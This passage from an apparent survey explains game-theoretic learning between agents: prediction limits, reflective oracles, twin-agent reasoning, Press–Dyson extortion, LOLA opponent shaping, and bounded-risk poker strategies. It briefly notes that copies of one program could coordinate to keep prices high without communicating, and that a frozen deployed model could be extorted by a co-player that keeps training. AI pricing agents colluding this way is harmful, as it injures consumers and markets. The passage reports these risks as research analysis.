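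After any given number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so A could have arrived at only finitely many values of p. If payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, there is zero probability that one of these values is exactly the one needed for A to randomise. So neither player randomises, and at least one forecast is bad. The proof for players that care about the future is longer because they can follow complicated conditional plans, but it also relies on this kind of coincidence having zero probability.

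Even well-founded beliefs don't guarantee correct predictions. Foster and Young consider players who correctly base their forecasts on the distribution of payoffs that play has revealed so far. Such forecasts can be right on average across all the opponents a player might have and still be wrong about almost every individual opponent.

An outside observer who tests only the overall frequencies of play may miss the failure. If both players use fictitious play in ordinary matching pennies, their overall frequencies of heads approach one half, as in equilibrium. Each player therefore forecasts heads with a probability near one half, while the other's true probability in each round is 0 or 1.

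Foster and Young's theorem depends on exact optimisation, so it does not cover a player that tosses a coin whenever two actions are nearly equally good. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* relaxes this assumption by studying players who are almost rational. Each adopts a hypothesis about the other, often tests it against recent actions, and replaces it when it fails. The theorem also has a corollary for every finite game, but it shows only that, if the shifts in payoffs can be arbitrarily large, the game has some chance, possibly tiny, of turning into one where prediction fails.

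Poor prediction doesn't have to hurt a player, either. In matching pennies, a player that can't predict its opponent can still toss a fair coin and get its security level of 0. Prediction matters more in games where the security level is much lower than the payoff from cooperation.

### Making the circle consistent

If two programs each try to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes. Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that can consult the device.

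Each question is whether a program T, given an input x, will output 1 with probability greater than a number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. It also has some freedom when T might run forever without producing an output.

The oracle avoids contradictions because it can sometimes answer at random. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. A definite yes would make it output 0, and a definite no would make it output 1, so both answers would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case in which the oracle may randomise. The equilibrium in matching pennies is similar, because a fair coin is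 the only policy that a perfect predictor can't exploit.

Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a class of policies that contains every policy an ordinary computer could follow, along with the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the class itself. An agent that gives every policy in the class some probability therefore has a grain of truth about other agents built the same way. If the agents know the game, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to them.

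This is consistent with the impossibility results. Nachbar's theorem still holds, so the class must break one of his conditions. It apparently breaks the condition that every policy that randomises must have a deterministic version, because the oracle's random answers can't always be replaced by fixed ones. Foster and Young's theorem holds for almost all payoffs. The payoffs that a program can compute exactly could all be exceptions, because they are so few among the real numbers that together they have probability zero.

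An optimal Bayesian agent that doesn't know the rules of its environment may never try the actions that would correct its beliefs if one wrong action can do permanent damage. Dogmatic priors, for example, keep AIXI to one policy. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. They prove that if all the agents do this, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any unknown environment that a computer could simulate.

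Thompson sampling succeeds because it keeps exploring, including in ways that a cautious agent would avoid. The standard for success is also lenient, because it compares an agent only with the best it could do from its current position. An agent that has already ruined its prospects can still meet the standard by doing as well as it can from then on.

### Agents that predict themselves

In the approaches described so far, an agent predicts everything except its own actions, which it chooses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), an extended version of Leike and colleagues' paper, also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, base a general theory on such self-prediction.

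Each hypothesis that an *embedded Bayesian agent* considers is a whole "universe", which gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for everything it observes. After each step, the agent updates its hypotheses on both what it did and what it saw, so its own behaviour can be evidence about other agents. If A and B come from the same base model, and A notices that it tends to wait at doorways, A has reason to expect that B will wait too.

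Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents may be similar because they share an origin or because they independently reached the same solution. They also show that an agent that gives simpler universes a higher starting probability will always expect some similarity between itself and its surroundings, because one program used twice has a shorter description than two different programs.

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows how similarity can change behaviour. Two identical copies of an agent play a single round with the same payoffs as in the tit-for-tat example: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. Suppose the agent assigns probability m to its copy making the same choice. Its expected payoff is 3m given that it cooperates and m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m given that it defects. Cooperating looks better if m is above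 5/7. For a perfect copy, where m = 1, the agent expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would most like to learn it had taken, whereas causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. The copy cooperates with some probability c, which the agent's choice doesn't affect. Cooperating then earns 3c and defecting earns 1 + 4c, so defecting is better by at least 1 point whatever c is. On the causal view, an agent that cooperates has mistaken a sign of a good outcome for a cause of one. Nash equilibrium builds in this view, because it requires that no player would gain by changing its own action while everyone else's policy stayed the same.

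Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a new standard, the *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about itself and how its behaviour correlates with that of others. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents converge approximately to such an equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Additional conditions are required for convergence to an *embedded equilibrium*, in which the agents respond to the similarities that actually exist and not just to those they believe in. To supply the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues construct a "reflective universal inductor", which is an alternative to the reflective oracle and can predict universes containing agents that use the same inductor.

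They reply that the causal objection ignores real information. They argue that an agent that is part of the world it is predicting can't sensibly treat its choice as an outside intervention when the same kind of process is producing its copy's choice. They also cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who constructed cases in which causal decision theory leads an agent to make inconsistent choices over time. Finally, they argue that similarity is not a special assumption, because it follows from preferring simple explanations.

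The last point supports the belief that a copy will act the same way, but not the decision to cooperate. A causal decision theorist can agree that m is close to 1 and still say that the agent would have earned more by defecting. The dispute matters less to a developer choosing a program for both copies, because that choice affects what both do. Even on causal grounds, it is better to build a pair that cooperates.

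The agent also needs an accurate m. If it wrongly believes that a stranger that always defects is a copy of itself, it earns 0 instead of 1. Even genuine copies may behave differently. Ye and colleagues found that changing a prompt's layout could shift the same language model's cooperation rate by more than 70 percentage points. Cooperation between copies may also harm others. For example, two pricing programs could use the same reasoning to keep prices high without exchanging messages.

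### What accurate prediction leaves unprotected

All these guarantees are for the long run, and a learner can do badly before then. In the running example, suppose that a bad meeting loses the learner 100 points, and that the learner gives a 99% probability to its partner's policy being "always cooperate" and 1% to "cooperate ten times, then exploit". Both policies produce the same behaviour in the first ten meetings, so those meetings leave the probabilities unchanged. The learner then values the eleventh meeting at 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 100 = 1.97, which is better than staying out.

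If the partner is following the second policy, the learner loses 100 points in that meeting and finishes the eleven rounds 81 points behind a learner that always stayed out. Its beliefs still contained a grain of truth, and it made only one bad prediction, after which it knows exactly what its partner will do. The limit on its total prediction loss depends on the 1% and not on the payoffs, so it doesn't limit how many points a wrong prediction can lose.

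Meulemans and colleagues point out that an agent whose prior favours simple hypotheses should learn quickly when the truth is simple, because the true hypothesis starts with a fairly high probability. But the bound limits only the total error, not when it occurs. A simple policy can switch behaviour after ten meetings or after ten thousand, so some errors may come late.

The agents in these constructions also can't be built exactly. Leike and colleagues show that a reflective oracle isn't computable, although a program can produce a series of answers that gets as close to one as desired. Their program keeps a table of answers to the first k questions, tests it by running the programs those questions are about for k steps, and then extends it. For just ten questions at the precision the method uses, there are more than 10³⁰ possible tables. No one can tell from the answers so far how close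 they are to their final values, so a developer wouldn't know when the approximation was good enough to rely on.

Any real system can only consider a smaller class of policies, which brings back Nachbar's problem. The class of policies with limited memory, or of those that some limited kind of program can carry out, typically satisfies his diversity condition. In games such as matching pennies, a learner that can predict every policy in such a class needs a more complicated policy than any of them to make full use of its predictions. If two such learners play each other, each one's policy will be too complicated for the other's model.

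## Can an agent that adapts to others be exploited by them?

A learner that adapts by a simple rule can be manipulated, because a co-player that knows the rule can predict how the learner will change and choose its own actions to steer that change. A learner is hard to manipulate when its policy is too complicated for its co-player's model to capture.

### An exploiter that loses to simpler learners

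In *The Role of Reactivity in Multiagent Learning*, Banerjee and Peng (2004) found that some simple learners could beat PHC-Exploiter, an algorithm designed to exploit them. Chang and Kaelbling (2001) introduced the algorithm in *Playing is believing*. The learners it targets use policy hill-climbing (PHC). They estimate the value of each action and, after every round, slightly raise the probability of choosing the action that looks best.

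Suppose the exploiter and the hill-climber are playing matching pennies. The exploiter wins a point if the coins differ and loses one if they match, and the hill-climber has drifted to playing tails every time.

1. The exploiter plays heads every time. It wins every round at first, while the hill-climber moves slowly towards heads.
2. Once the hill-climber plays heads more than half the time, the exploiter starts to lose on average. It gradually shifts from heads towards a fair coin, which limits its losses but still draws the hill-climber towards heads.
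3. When the hill-climber plays heads every time, the exploiter switches to tails at once, and the cycle repeats with the coins reversed.

The exploiter gains an average of 0.5 points a round in the first stage and loses about 0.17 in the second. The two stages take equally long, so it averages one sixth of a point a round in a game whose security level is 0. This assumes that the exploiter knows the hill-climber's current policy and step size. In Chang and Kaelbling's test, it had to estimate both from the last 5,000 rounds, and it gained 0.08 points a round against WoLF-PHC, the variant that changes its learning rate. The hill-climber never detects the exploitation because it treats the other player's policy as fixed.

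Chang and Kaelbling's results suggested that their algorithm would at least match its equilibrium payoff against any "fair" opponent, meaning one with no more memory and no richer beliefs about others than the algorithm has. Banerjee and Peng found fair opponents that beat it. To explain the results in matching pennies, they introduced *reactivity*, which measures how fast a learner can adapt to an unexpected change in its opponent's policy. In some games, reactivity roughly predicts how well a player does.

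*Reactivity and safe learning in multi-agent systems* (2006) shows that more reactive learners are also more sensitive to noise, as the Q-learner with a high learning rate was. It also argues that no learner can deliberately avoid exploitation. That can't apply to a player that always tosses a fair coin in matching pennies, since nobody can beat it on average. The claim is presumably about players that learn in the hope of earning more than their security level.

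### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Faster reactions are no help against a co-player that never changes. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, describe fixed strategies that remember only the last round and still force an unequal division on any opponent. Use the payoffs from the tit-for-tat example: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. If X is the extortioner and Y the victim, their long-run average scores satisfy

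s_X − 1 = χ × (s_Y − 1)

whatever Y does. The 1 is the payoff from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. With χ at 3, the extortioner gains three points above mutual defection for every point the victim gains.

One strategy that achieves this is:

| Last round | Probability that X cooperates next | Change from its last action | (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
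| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only X cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only Y cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, so it shows how much X's probability of cooperating rises or falls. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because that probability can't keep rising or falling for ever. The last column is always 26 times the third, so it averages zero too, which gives the relation above. Press and Dyson prove the general result with determinants.

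The victim's own cooperation decides how much there is to divide:

| Victim cooperates | Victim's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| In a random half of rounds | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A victim that wants the highest score should therefore always cooperate, although the extortioner then defects in 36% of rounds. Press and Dyson simulated victims that improved their own scores in small steps against an extortioner with χ = 5. Every victim they tried ended at the extortioner's best outcome, where the extortioner scores 3.94 and the victim 1.59, though they had no proof that this always happens. A longer memory doesn't help the victim, because some strategy with a short memory would give the same scores.

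Giving in to a fixed extortioner is the right choice even by the standard of policy regret, because steady cooperation earns 1.91 while steady defection earns 1. The learner also stays above its security level of 1. Its loss is the difference between 1.91 and the 3 it could earn with a fair partner.

Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner may change its strategy. Press and Dyson compare this case to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A victim that models the extortioner as another learner may defect for a while, hoping the extortioner will lower χ. If the extortioner's strategy is fixed, the victim loses 0.91 points a round by refusing and does not lower χ.

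Experiments with people fit this distinction. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, found that people refused to cooperate fully with extortioners. They lost money by refusing, but the extortioners lost more, and extortion earned less than generosity in the end. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, the extortionate strategy did better than the generous one when games were long and people knew they were playing a computer, perhaps because they saw no point in punishing a program that wouldn't change.

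Extortioners also do badly against one another. If both players enforce the relation with χ at 3, each must score 1. This helps to explain why extortion can't be the final outcome of evolution within one population, according to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), although it can help cooperation to emerge. Extortion has much better prospects when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it.

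### Learning to steer another learner

Press and Dyson derived their strategies by hand, whereas a learning-aware agent finds its own way to influence a co-player by predicting how its actions will affect what the co-player learns. The best-known method is LOLA, introduced by Foerster, Chen and colleagues in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017).

Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that set the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected returns. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that most increases V₁ while θ₂ stays the same:

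change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁ means the rate of change with respect to θ₁, and δ is the step size. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase its return *after* the co-player's next learning step. It assumes that this will be a naive step of η∇₂V₂, which leads to the update

change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent would gain from changes in the co-player's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how far the agent can alter the direction of the co-player's next step by changing its own policy. Their product pushes the agent towards policies that lead the co-player to learn behaviour that benefits the agent.

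Suppose the learner cooperates with probability x after a round in which its partner cooperated, and otherwise defects. The partner cooperates in each round with probability y. With the payoffs above, their average scores are

V₁ = 1 + 4y − xy − xy²
V₂ = 1 − y + 4xy − xy²

At x = y = 0.5, raising x directly lowers the learner's payoff by 0.75 per unit, so a naive learner lowers x and rewards cooperation less. But the learner gains 3 per unit increase in y, and raising x increases the partner's incentive to cooperate by 3 per unit. The extra term is therefore 9η. When η is more than 1/12, this term outweighs the direct loss and the LOLA agent raises x. It learns to return cooperation because doing so makes the partner more cooperative.

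Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that pays −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when only one agent defects. In 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat about 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive pairs. In a separate comparison, a learner's average score depended on both methods:

| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
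|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA agent | −1.28 | −1.04 |

The LOLA agent earns more than the naive learner it steers, but the naive learner also earns more than it would against another naive learner. The naive learner does worse than it would under a fair deal but better than under mutual defection, much like a player who gives in to an extortioner.

These results depend on LOLA reading the co-player's parameters directly, which it can't do when the co-player's internal state is hidden. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the parameters from the co-player's actions. In their Coin Game, each of two agents earns a point for picking up any coin, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin is its colour. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they could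 read each other's parameters, and about 60% were when they had to estimate them. The estimates can't recover the true parameters, because many different parameter settings of a neural network produce the same behaviour.

A second family of methods avoids calculating the co-player's learning step. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, explain that these methods extend the learner's time horizon over many of the co-player's updates. The learner keeps its policy fixed while the co-player repeatedly updates, then revises that policy based on its own total reward over the whole period. It can learn how to influence the co-player by trial and error, without an equation for the co-player's learning rule. But the method divides agents into naive learners that update often and "meta-learners" that update slowly.

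### When both agents try to steer

Both families usually assume that the other agent is a naive learner, so when two learning-aware agents meet, each wrongly expects the other to follow its lead. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and links it to LOLA's known tendency to push agents away from policies where their learning should settle. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces this failure to agents that accelerate because they expect their opponent to respond.

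Later methods partly fix this problem. COLA tries to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent. Stable Opponent Shaping mixes LOLA with a related method called look-ahead, which has strong convergence guarantees, according to *LOQA* (2024). Another remedy is for an agent to assume that its co-player uses LOLA. Foerster and colleagues tried this against an ordinary LOLA agent and found that both agents did slightly worse than a LOLA pair, scoring −1.17 and −1.14. They left open whether an adversary that searched more widely could exploit LOLA.

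Meulemans and colleagues see the naive-learner assumption as one case of the circular prediction that their theory of embedded agents addresses. Weis and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, take a more practical approach and give the agents no rule about how others learn.

### From extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues trained agents on 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both agents got 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other got −1. Each agent was a small neural network with a memory of the whole game. It played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, which consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told whom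 they were playing, so they had to work it out from the moves.

The researchers used two training methods. One was A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning, which treats the other agent as part of the environment. The other was Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which trains a network to predict the game, including the agent's own actions. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and raises the probability of the actions that do best.

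With both methods, pairs of learning agents came to cooperate, in results averaged over 10 runs with different random seeds. The researchers then changed the training in two ways:

- **With labels.** Agents learned at the start of each game whether they faced another learner or a fixed strategy, and in the second case the strategy's probabilities.
- **Without fixed strategies.** Agents trained only against another learner. For PPI, the researchers also replaced the initial training data with games of random moves.

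Both changes led to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation depended on *in-context* adaptation, in which an agent changes its behaviour during a game in response to what it sees, while its network's parameters stay the same. An agent that already knows its opponent, or always meets the same kind, gains little from learning to adapt this way.

To find out how the skill leads to cooperation, they separated the process into steps, again with 10 seeds for PPI:

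1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify an opponent within a game and move towards the best response.
2. They froze this agent's network and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using its tendency to adapt to draw it into unequal cooperation.
3. They trained two such extortioners against each other. During a game, each agent's pressure made the other more cooperative. Training reinforced this, and the pair moved towards mutual cooperation.

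In mixed training, the same agent adapts quickly within a game, which leaves it open to extortion, and slowly between games, which lets it learn to extort others. When both agents adapt in both ways, neither can keep the larger share.

The A2C agents were less reliable. Their extortioner earned about 1.25 a round in the second step, compared with about 0.9 for PPI, possibly because it had found an irregular trick against one network. In the third step, with only five seeds, some A2C pairs started to cooperate and then fell back into mutual defection.

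The experiment therefore supports an explanation for one game between two small networks that see each other's every move. It doesn't show that the same process works with more agents, hidden actions or harms that can't be undone. The fixed strategies remembered only one round, so the agents never practised against a patient deceiver. Weis and colleagues also use 100 rounds to approximate an endless game, but more capable agents might learn to defect as the last round approaches.

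Weis and colleagues suggest that their results could extend to large AI models, which already adapt to what they read and train on varied data. They didn't test this, and their second step gives a reason for caution. Once a company finishes training a model, its network no longer changes but it still adapts during a conversation, much like the frozen agent. A co-player that kept training against the model might learn to extort it, and the model couldn't learn to resist.

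If a learner faces a practised co-player and can't keep learning itself, the second step is the better guide to whether it should keep its distance. Others can't steer an agent that doesn't respond to them. But in this experiment, agents without a strong habit of adapting ended at 0 points a round, while the adaptable pairs approached 1. A learner that expects its co-players to be as adaptable as it is has more reason to accept the risk of being steered.

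### Does the power to leave limit extortion?

None of these learners could leave the game. If a victim can leave, an extortioner has to offer it at least its outside option. In Press and Dyson's game, a victim that always cooperates earns

(12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ)

Suppose leaving is free and the victim knows what it would earn elsewhere. It should stay only if this score is at least as high, which limits χ:

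| Outside option per round | Highest χ the victim should accept | Extortioner's average at that χ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | Approaches 4.33 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.00 |

An outside option worth 1 point a round or less doesn't protect the victim, which can already guarantee itself 1 by defecting. A better option limits the victim's loss but doesn't make the division fair. If the option is worth 2, the victim may stay for 2 points a round while the extortioner earns 3.67.

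This cap is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental result. In the closest experiment, the stronger side had the power to end a relationship. Students in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) played 60 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, earning 30 cents each when both cooperated and 10 cents each when both defected. One "double player" in each group played against two others. In some groups, the double player could replace one of them with a waiting player after every ten rounds.

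The researchers classed double players as extortioners if they cooperated at least 10% less than their partners but still made cooperation profitable for them. Of the 29 double players who could replace a partner, 13 were extortioners, compared with 1 of the 17 who couldn't. Extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1, whereas both sides averaged 22.1 cents in the other groups with replacement. A replaced player earned nothing for at least ten rounds, so the partners' outside option was even worse than mutual defection. The result fits the idea that a poor outside option makes a player easier to extort, but it doesn't show what happens when the victim can leave.

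*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* studies a game in which either player can leave to find a new opponent. A player that has defected once against Grim can start again elsewhere instead of defecting for ever. The paper also cites a 1992 study by Viktor Vanberg and Roger Congleton, in which a strategy of leaving after the other player defects did better than tit-for-tat in computer tournaments. Both results concern defectors and don't cover extortioners that leave their partners just enough to make staying worthwhile.

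Leaving can also end cooperation, as it did in the optional prisoner's dilemma. *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (2020) finds that when strangers from a large, fully mixed population meet only once, the only stable outcome is for everyone to leave.

A learner may also misjudge its outside option, which is what it could earn with other partners. If it has dealt only with one extortioner, it may not know that fairer partners exist, and looking for them means risking bad first meetings. Even a learner that knows its outside option can leave only after it has seen a reason to, and by then one bad meeting may already have done lasting harm.

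## Can a learner limit what a wrong model of others may cost it?

Before acting on its model of a co-player, a learner can decide how much it is willing to lose if the model is wrong, instead of relying on its ability to leave. Most methods for this come from research on poker, where a computer can sometimes calculate the worst case exactly. Roboticists have developed looser versions for machines that move among people.

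### Measuring what a wrong model can cost

The *exploitability* of a policy is the gap between the learner's security level and the worst result the policy can bring:

exploitability of πᵢ = security level − min over π₋ᵢ of Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, choosing each move with equal probability has an exploitability of 0, and always playing Paper has an exploitability of 1. Researchers call a policy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε.

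Suppose the learner predicts that its opponent will always play Rock. It could toss a coin each round, playing Paper on heads and a random move on tails. It would average 0.5 points per round against Rock and −0.5 against Scissors. Biasing the coin toward heads would increase the learner's expected gain and its exploitability by the same amount.

### Trusting a model part of the way

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, describe a better compromise, the *restricted Nash response*. The learner assumes that its opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as it can. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) presents this as a game that opens with a chance move, which either forces the opponent to follow the model or leaves it free. Only the opponent sees the outcome. The restricted Nash response is the learner's policy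 in a Nash equilibrium of this modified game. As p rises from 0 to 1, the learner moves from full caution to complete trust in the model.

Against a predicted Rock player, the restricted responses are:

| p | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average score against Rock | Worst average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
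| Above 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the middle row, the learner replaces Scissors, which loses to Rock, with more Paper. It keeps some Rock because Rock beats Scissors, the move that would punish Paper. It gets two thirds of the possible gain with an exploitability of one third, which is half the exploitability of the coin toss at the same gain.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no policy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model. The restricted response maximises

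p × (payoff against the model) + (1 − p) × (worst-case payoff)

If the restricted response has the highest total, any policy that does better against the model must do worse in the worst case, because otherwise its total would be higher.

They tested the method on programs that play two-player Texas hold'em. They typically built each model from five million hands that the program had played against an opponent that called and raised at random. They then computed a best response to the model, and a restricted response with an exploitability of about 100. The unit is a thousandth of a small bet per hand, and a player that always folds loses 750. These are the results for two of the modelled programs, a weak one called A60 and a strong one called PsOpti4:

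| Strategy | Against the modelled program | Average against eight programs | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −142 | −701 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | 78 | −45 |
| Best response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | −231 |
| Restricted response to PsOpti4 | 85 | 43 | −23 |
| Near-equilibrium play | 93 (A60), 36 (PsOpti4) | 56 | 0 |

The best response to A60 lost to all seven other programs. The restricted response lost to four of them, but never by much. A wrong model still does some harm, since the restricted response to PsOpti4 did slightly worse on average than near-equilibrium play, which needs no model.

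A fairer test used two opponents that nobody had modelled. An adaptive player chose among four restricted responses according to how well each was doing, and won more from these opponents than near-equilibrium play did. When it chose among four best responses instead, it did poorly. Johanson and colleagues could calculate exploitability only in a simplified version of hold'em, so the true figures may differ. Few strangers would play the five million hands that the method needs.

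### Risking only what the other player has given away

A learner with a fixed p accepts some risk in every round. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm proposed a stricter rule in 2015, which Damer and Gini (2017) summarise in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*. The learner plays an equilibrium policy until its opponent makes a mistake that benefits that policy. It may then adapt to the opponent, but it never risks an expected loss larger than the expected gain it has already made.

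Suppose a player who moves too late in Rock-Paper-Scissors forfeits the round. If the opponent moves late once, the learner is 1 point ahead and can risk playing Paper for a round. If the opponent plays Rock, the learner is 2 points ahead and can try again. If the opponent plays Scissors, the learner is back to 0 and returns to random play. The learner doesn't count lucky wins, because it credits itself with the average result of its policy against the opponent's move.

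The learner's expected total therefore never falls below its security level. Even an opponent that forfeited on purpose to lure the learner into playing Paper can win back no more than it lost by forfeiting.

The drawback is that an equilibrium player gains nothing from many of its opponent's mistakes. Random play in Rock-Paper-Scissors averages 0 against every opponent that moves in time. Under this rule, the learner could watch its opponent play Rock a thousand times and still choose its own moves at random.

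An earlier rule by Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling avoids this by giving the learner a small allowance. In round n, the learner may risk 1/n more than before, adjusted for its gains and losses so far. These additions total about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds, so the learner may end up to that far below its security level in expectation, or less than 0.01 points a round. In return, it can act on a pattern that has not yet lost the opponent any points.

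### Checking a policy before playing it

In July 2026, Li and Huang, in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, described a learner that calculates the worst case of every policy before using it. They tested it mainly on Leduc hold'em, a tiny form of poker with six cards and two betting rounds. The learner starts with near-equilibrium play. At six points in a match of 800 hands, it does the following:

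1. **Detect deviations.** It groups similar situations, such as holding a pair and facing a raise, and counts how often the opponent takes each action in each group. It puts a confidence interval around each frequency. The intervals are wide enough that the chance of even one false alarm in the whole match is at most 5%, however often the learner checks. It flags an action only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
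2. **Build a cautious model.** The model starts as an equilibrium player. For each flagged action, the learner shifts the frequency by the smallest amount that the interval allows.
3. **Compute a response.** It calculates a restricted response to the model at its current p.
4. **Check the worst case.** It calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against this exact policy. If the exploitability is within a set budget, here 0.15 chips per hand, it may play the policy, and it tries up to two higher values of p. If not, it moves to a lower p.

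Suppose an equilibrium player would raise 20% of the time in some situation, and the opponent has raised in half of about 370 cases. By Li and Huang's formula, the interval for the opponent's raising rate runs from about 38% to 62%. Since 38% is more than 10 points above 20%, the learner flags the action and assumes the opponent raises 38% of the time. The true rate is probably nearer 50%, so the learner gives up some profit to avoid overreacting.

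The third step differs slightly from the original restricted response, which randomly chooses once per hand whether the opponent follows the model. Here the random choice is made again at every decision, an approach from Johanson and Bowling's *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*.

The gain from a given p depends on the opponent. When Li and Huang gave the learner an exact model of a player that called far too often, a p of 0.5 achieved 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. Against a player that deviated only mildly from equilibrium, the learner could achieve almost none of the possible gain within the budget.

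In the main comparison, the learner had to build its own models of 24 scripted opponents. Half made one or two glaring blunders, and half deviated a little in every decision. Gains are chips per hand above equilibrium play in the last fifth of the match:

| Method | Average gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
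| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | 11 | Not checked |
| Coin toss between equilibrium play and a best response | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |

The all-or-nothing rule plays equilibrium, tests suspected weaknesses in a tenth of hands, and switches to a full best response once the tests prove profitable. Li and Huang's method gained 6.2 times as much as this rule. The rule even lost to three opponents, because it kept running losing tests that remained inconclusive.

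Fixing p at 0.5 is simpler and gained almost as much. It also stayed within the budget, although nothing in the method ensured this. On a subset of the opponents, fixing p at 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65%. The check is therefore useful for ruling out such overshoots, but it adds little to the average gain. All the cautious methods also missed most of the possible gain, since 0.209 is only 18% of what an exact best response would have earned.

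### Why the limit survives an opponent that adapts

The worst case in the fourth step covers every policy the opponent could use in the next hand, including one chosen with full knowledge of the learner's policy and records. The opponent can influence which policy the learner picks, for example by faking a weakness, but the learner has already checked every policy it is willing to play against this worst case. A faked weakness can therefore make the learner's model wrong without raising the limit on its expected loss. An earlier method, *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, relies instead on a set of strategies that probably contains the opponent's real one, so its protection can fail if the set leaves that strategy out.

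Li and Huang tried three adaptive opponents. One played as a strong deviator until the learner tried to exploit it, then switched to the best response against the learner. The learner lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 without the budget. Against an opponent that played a best response in every hand, the learner's worst expected loss was 0.0633 chips, exactly the limit it had calculated for that policy.

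The researchers audited 36,000 hands across Leduc and two other small games and found no expected loss above the calculated limit, allowing 0.005 for rounding in the solver. Since the limit is proved by a theorem, the audit is mainly evidence that the software implements it correctly.

The theorem limits only the average loss. A player in Leduc can still lose up to 13 chips in a single hand, even with a policy whose exploitability is 0.15. The budget also applies to each hand separately, so over 800 hands an opponent could win 120 chips in expectation without exceeding it. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule is stricter because it limits the total. Both approaches treat each round as a new start in the same game, so neither would suit a learner that one bad round could put out of action.

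### Too little evidence to act on

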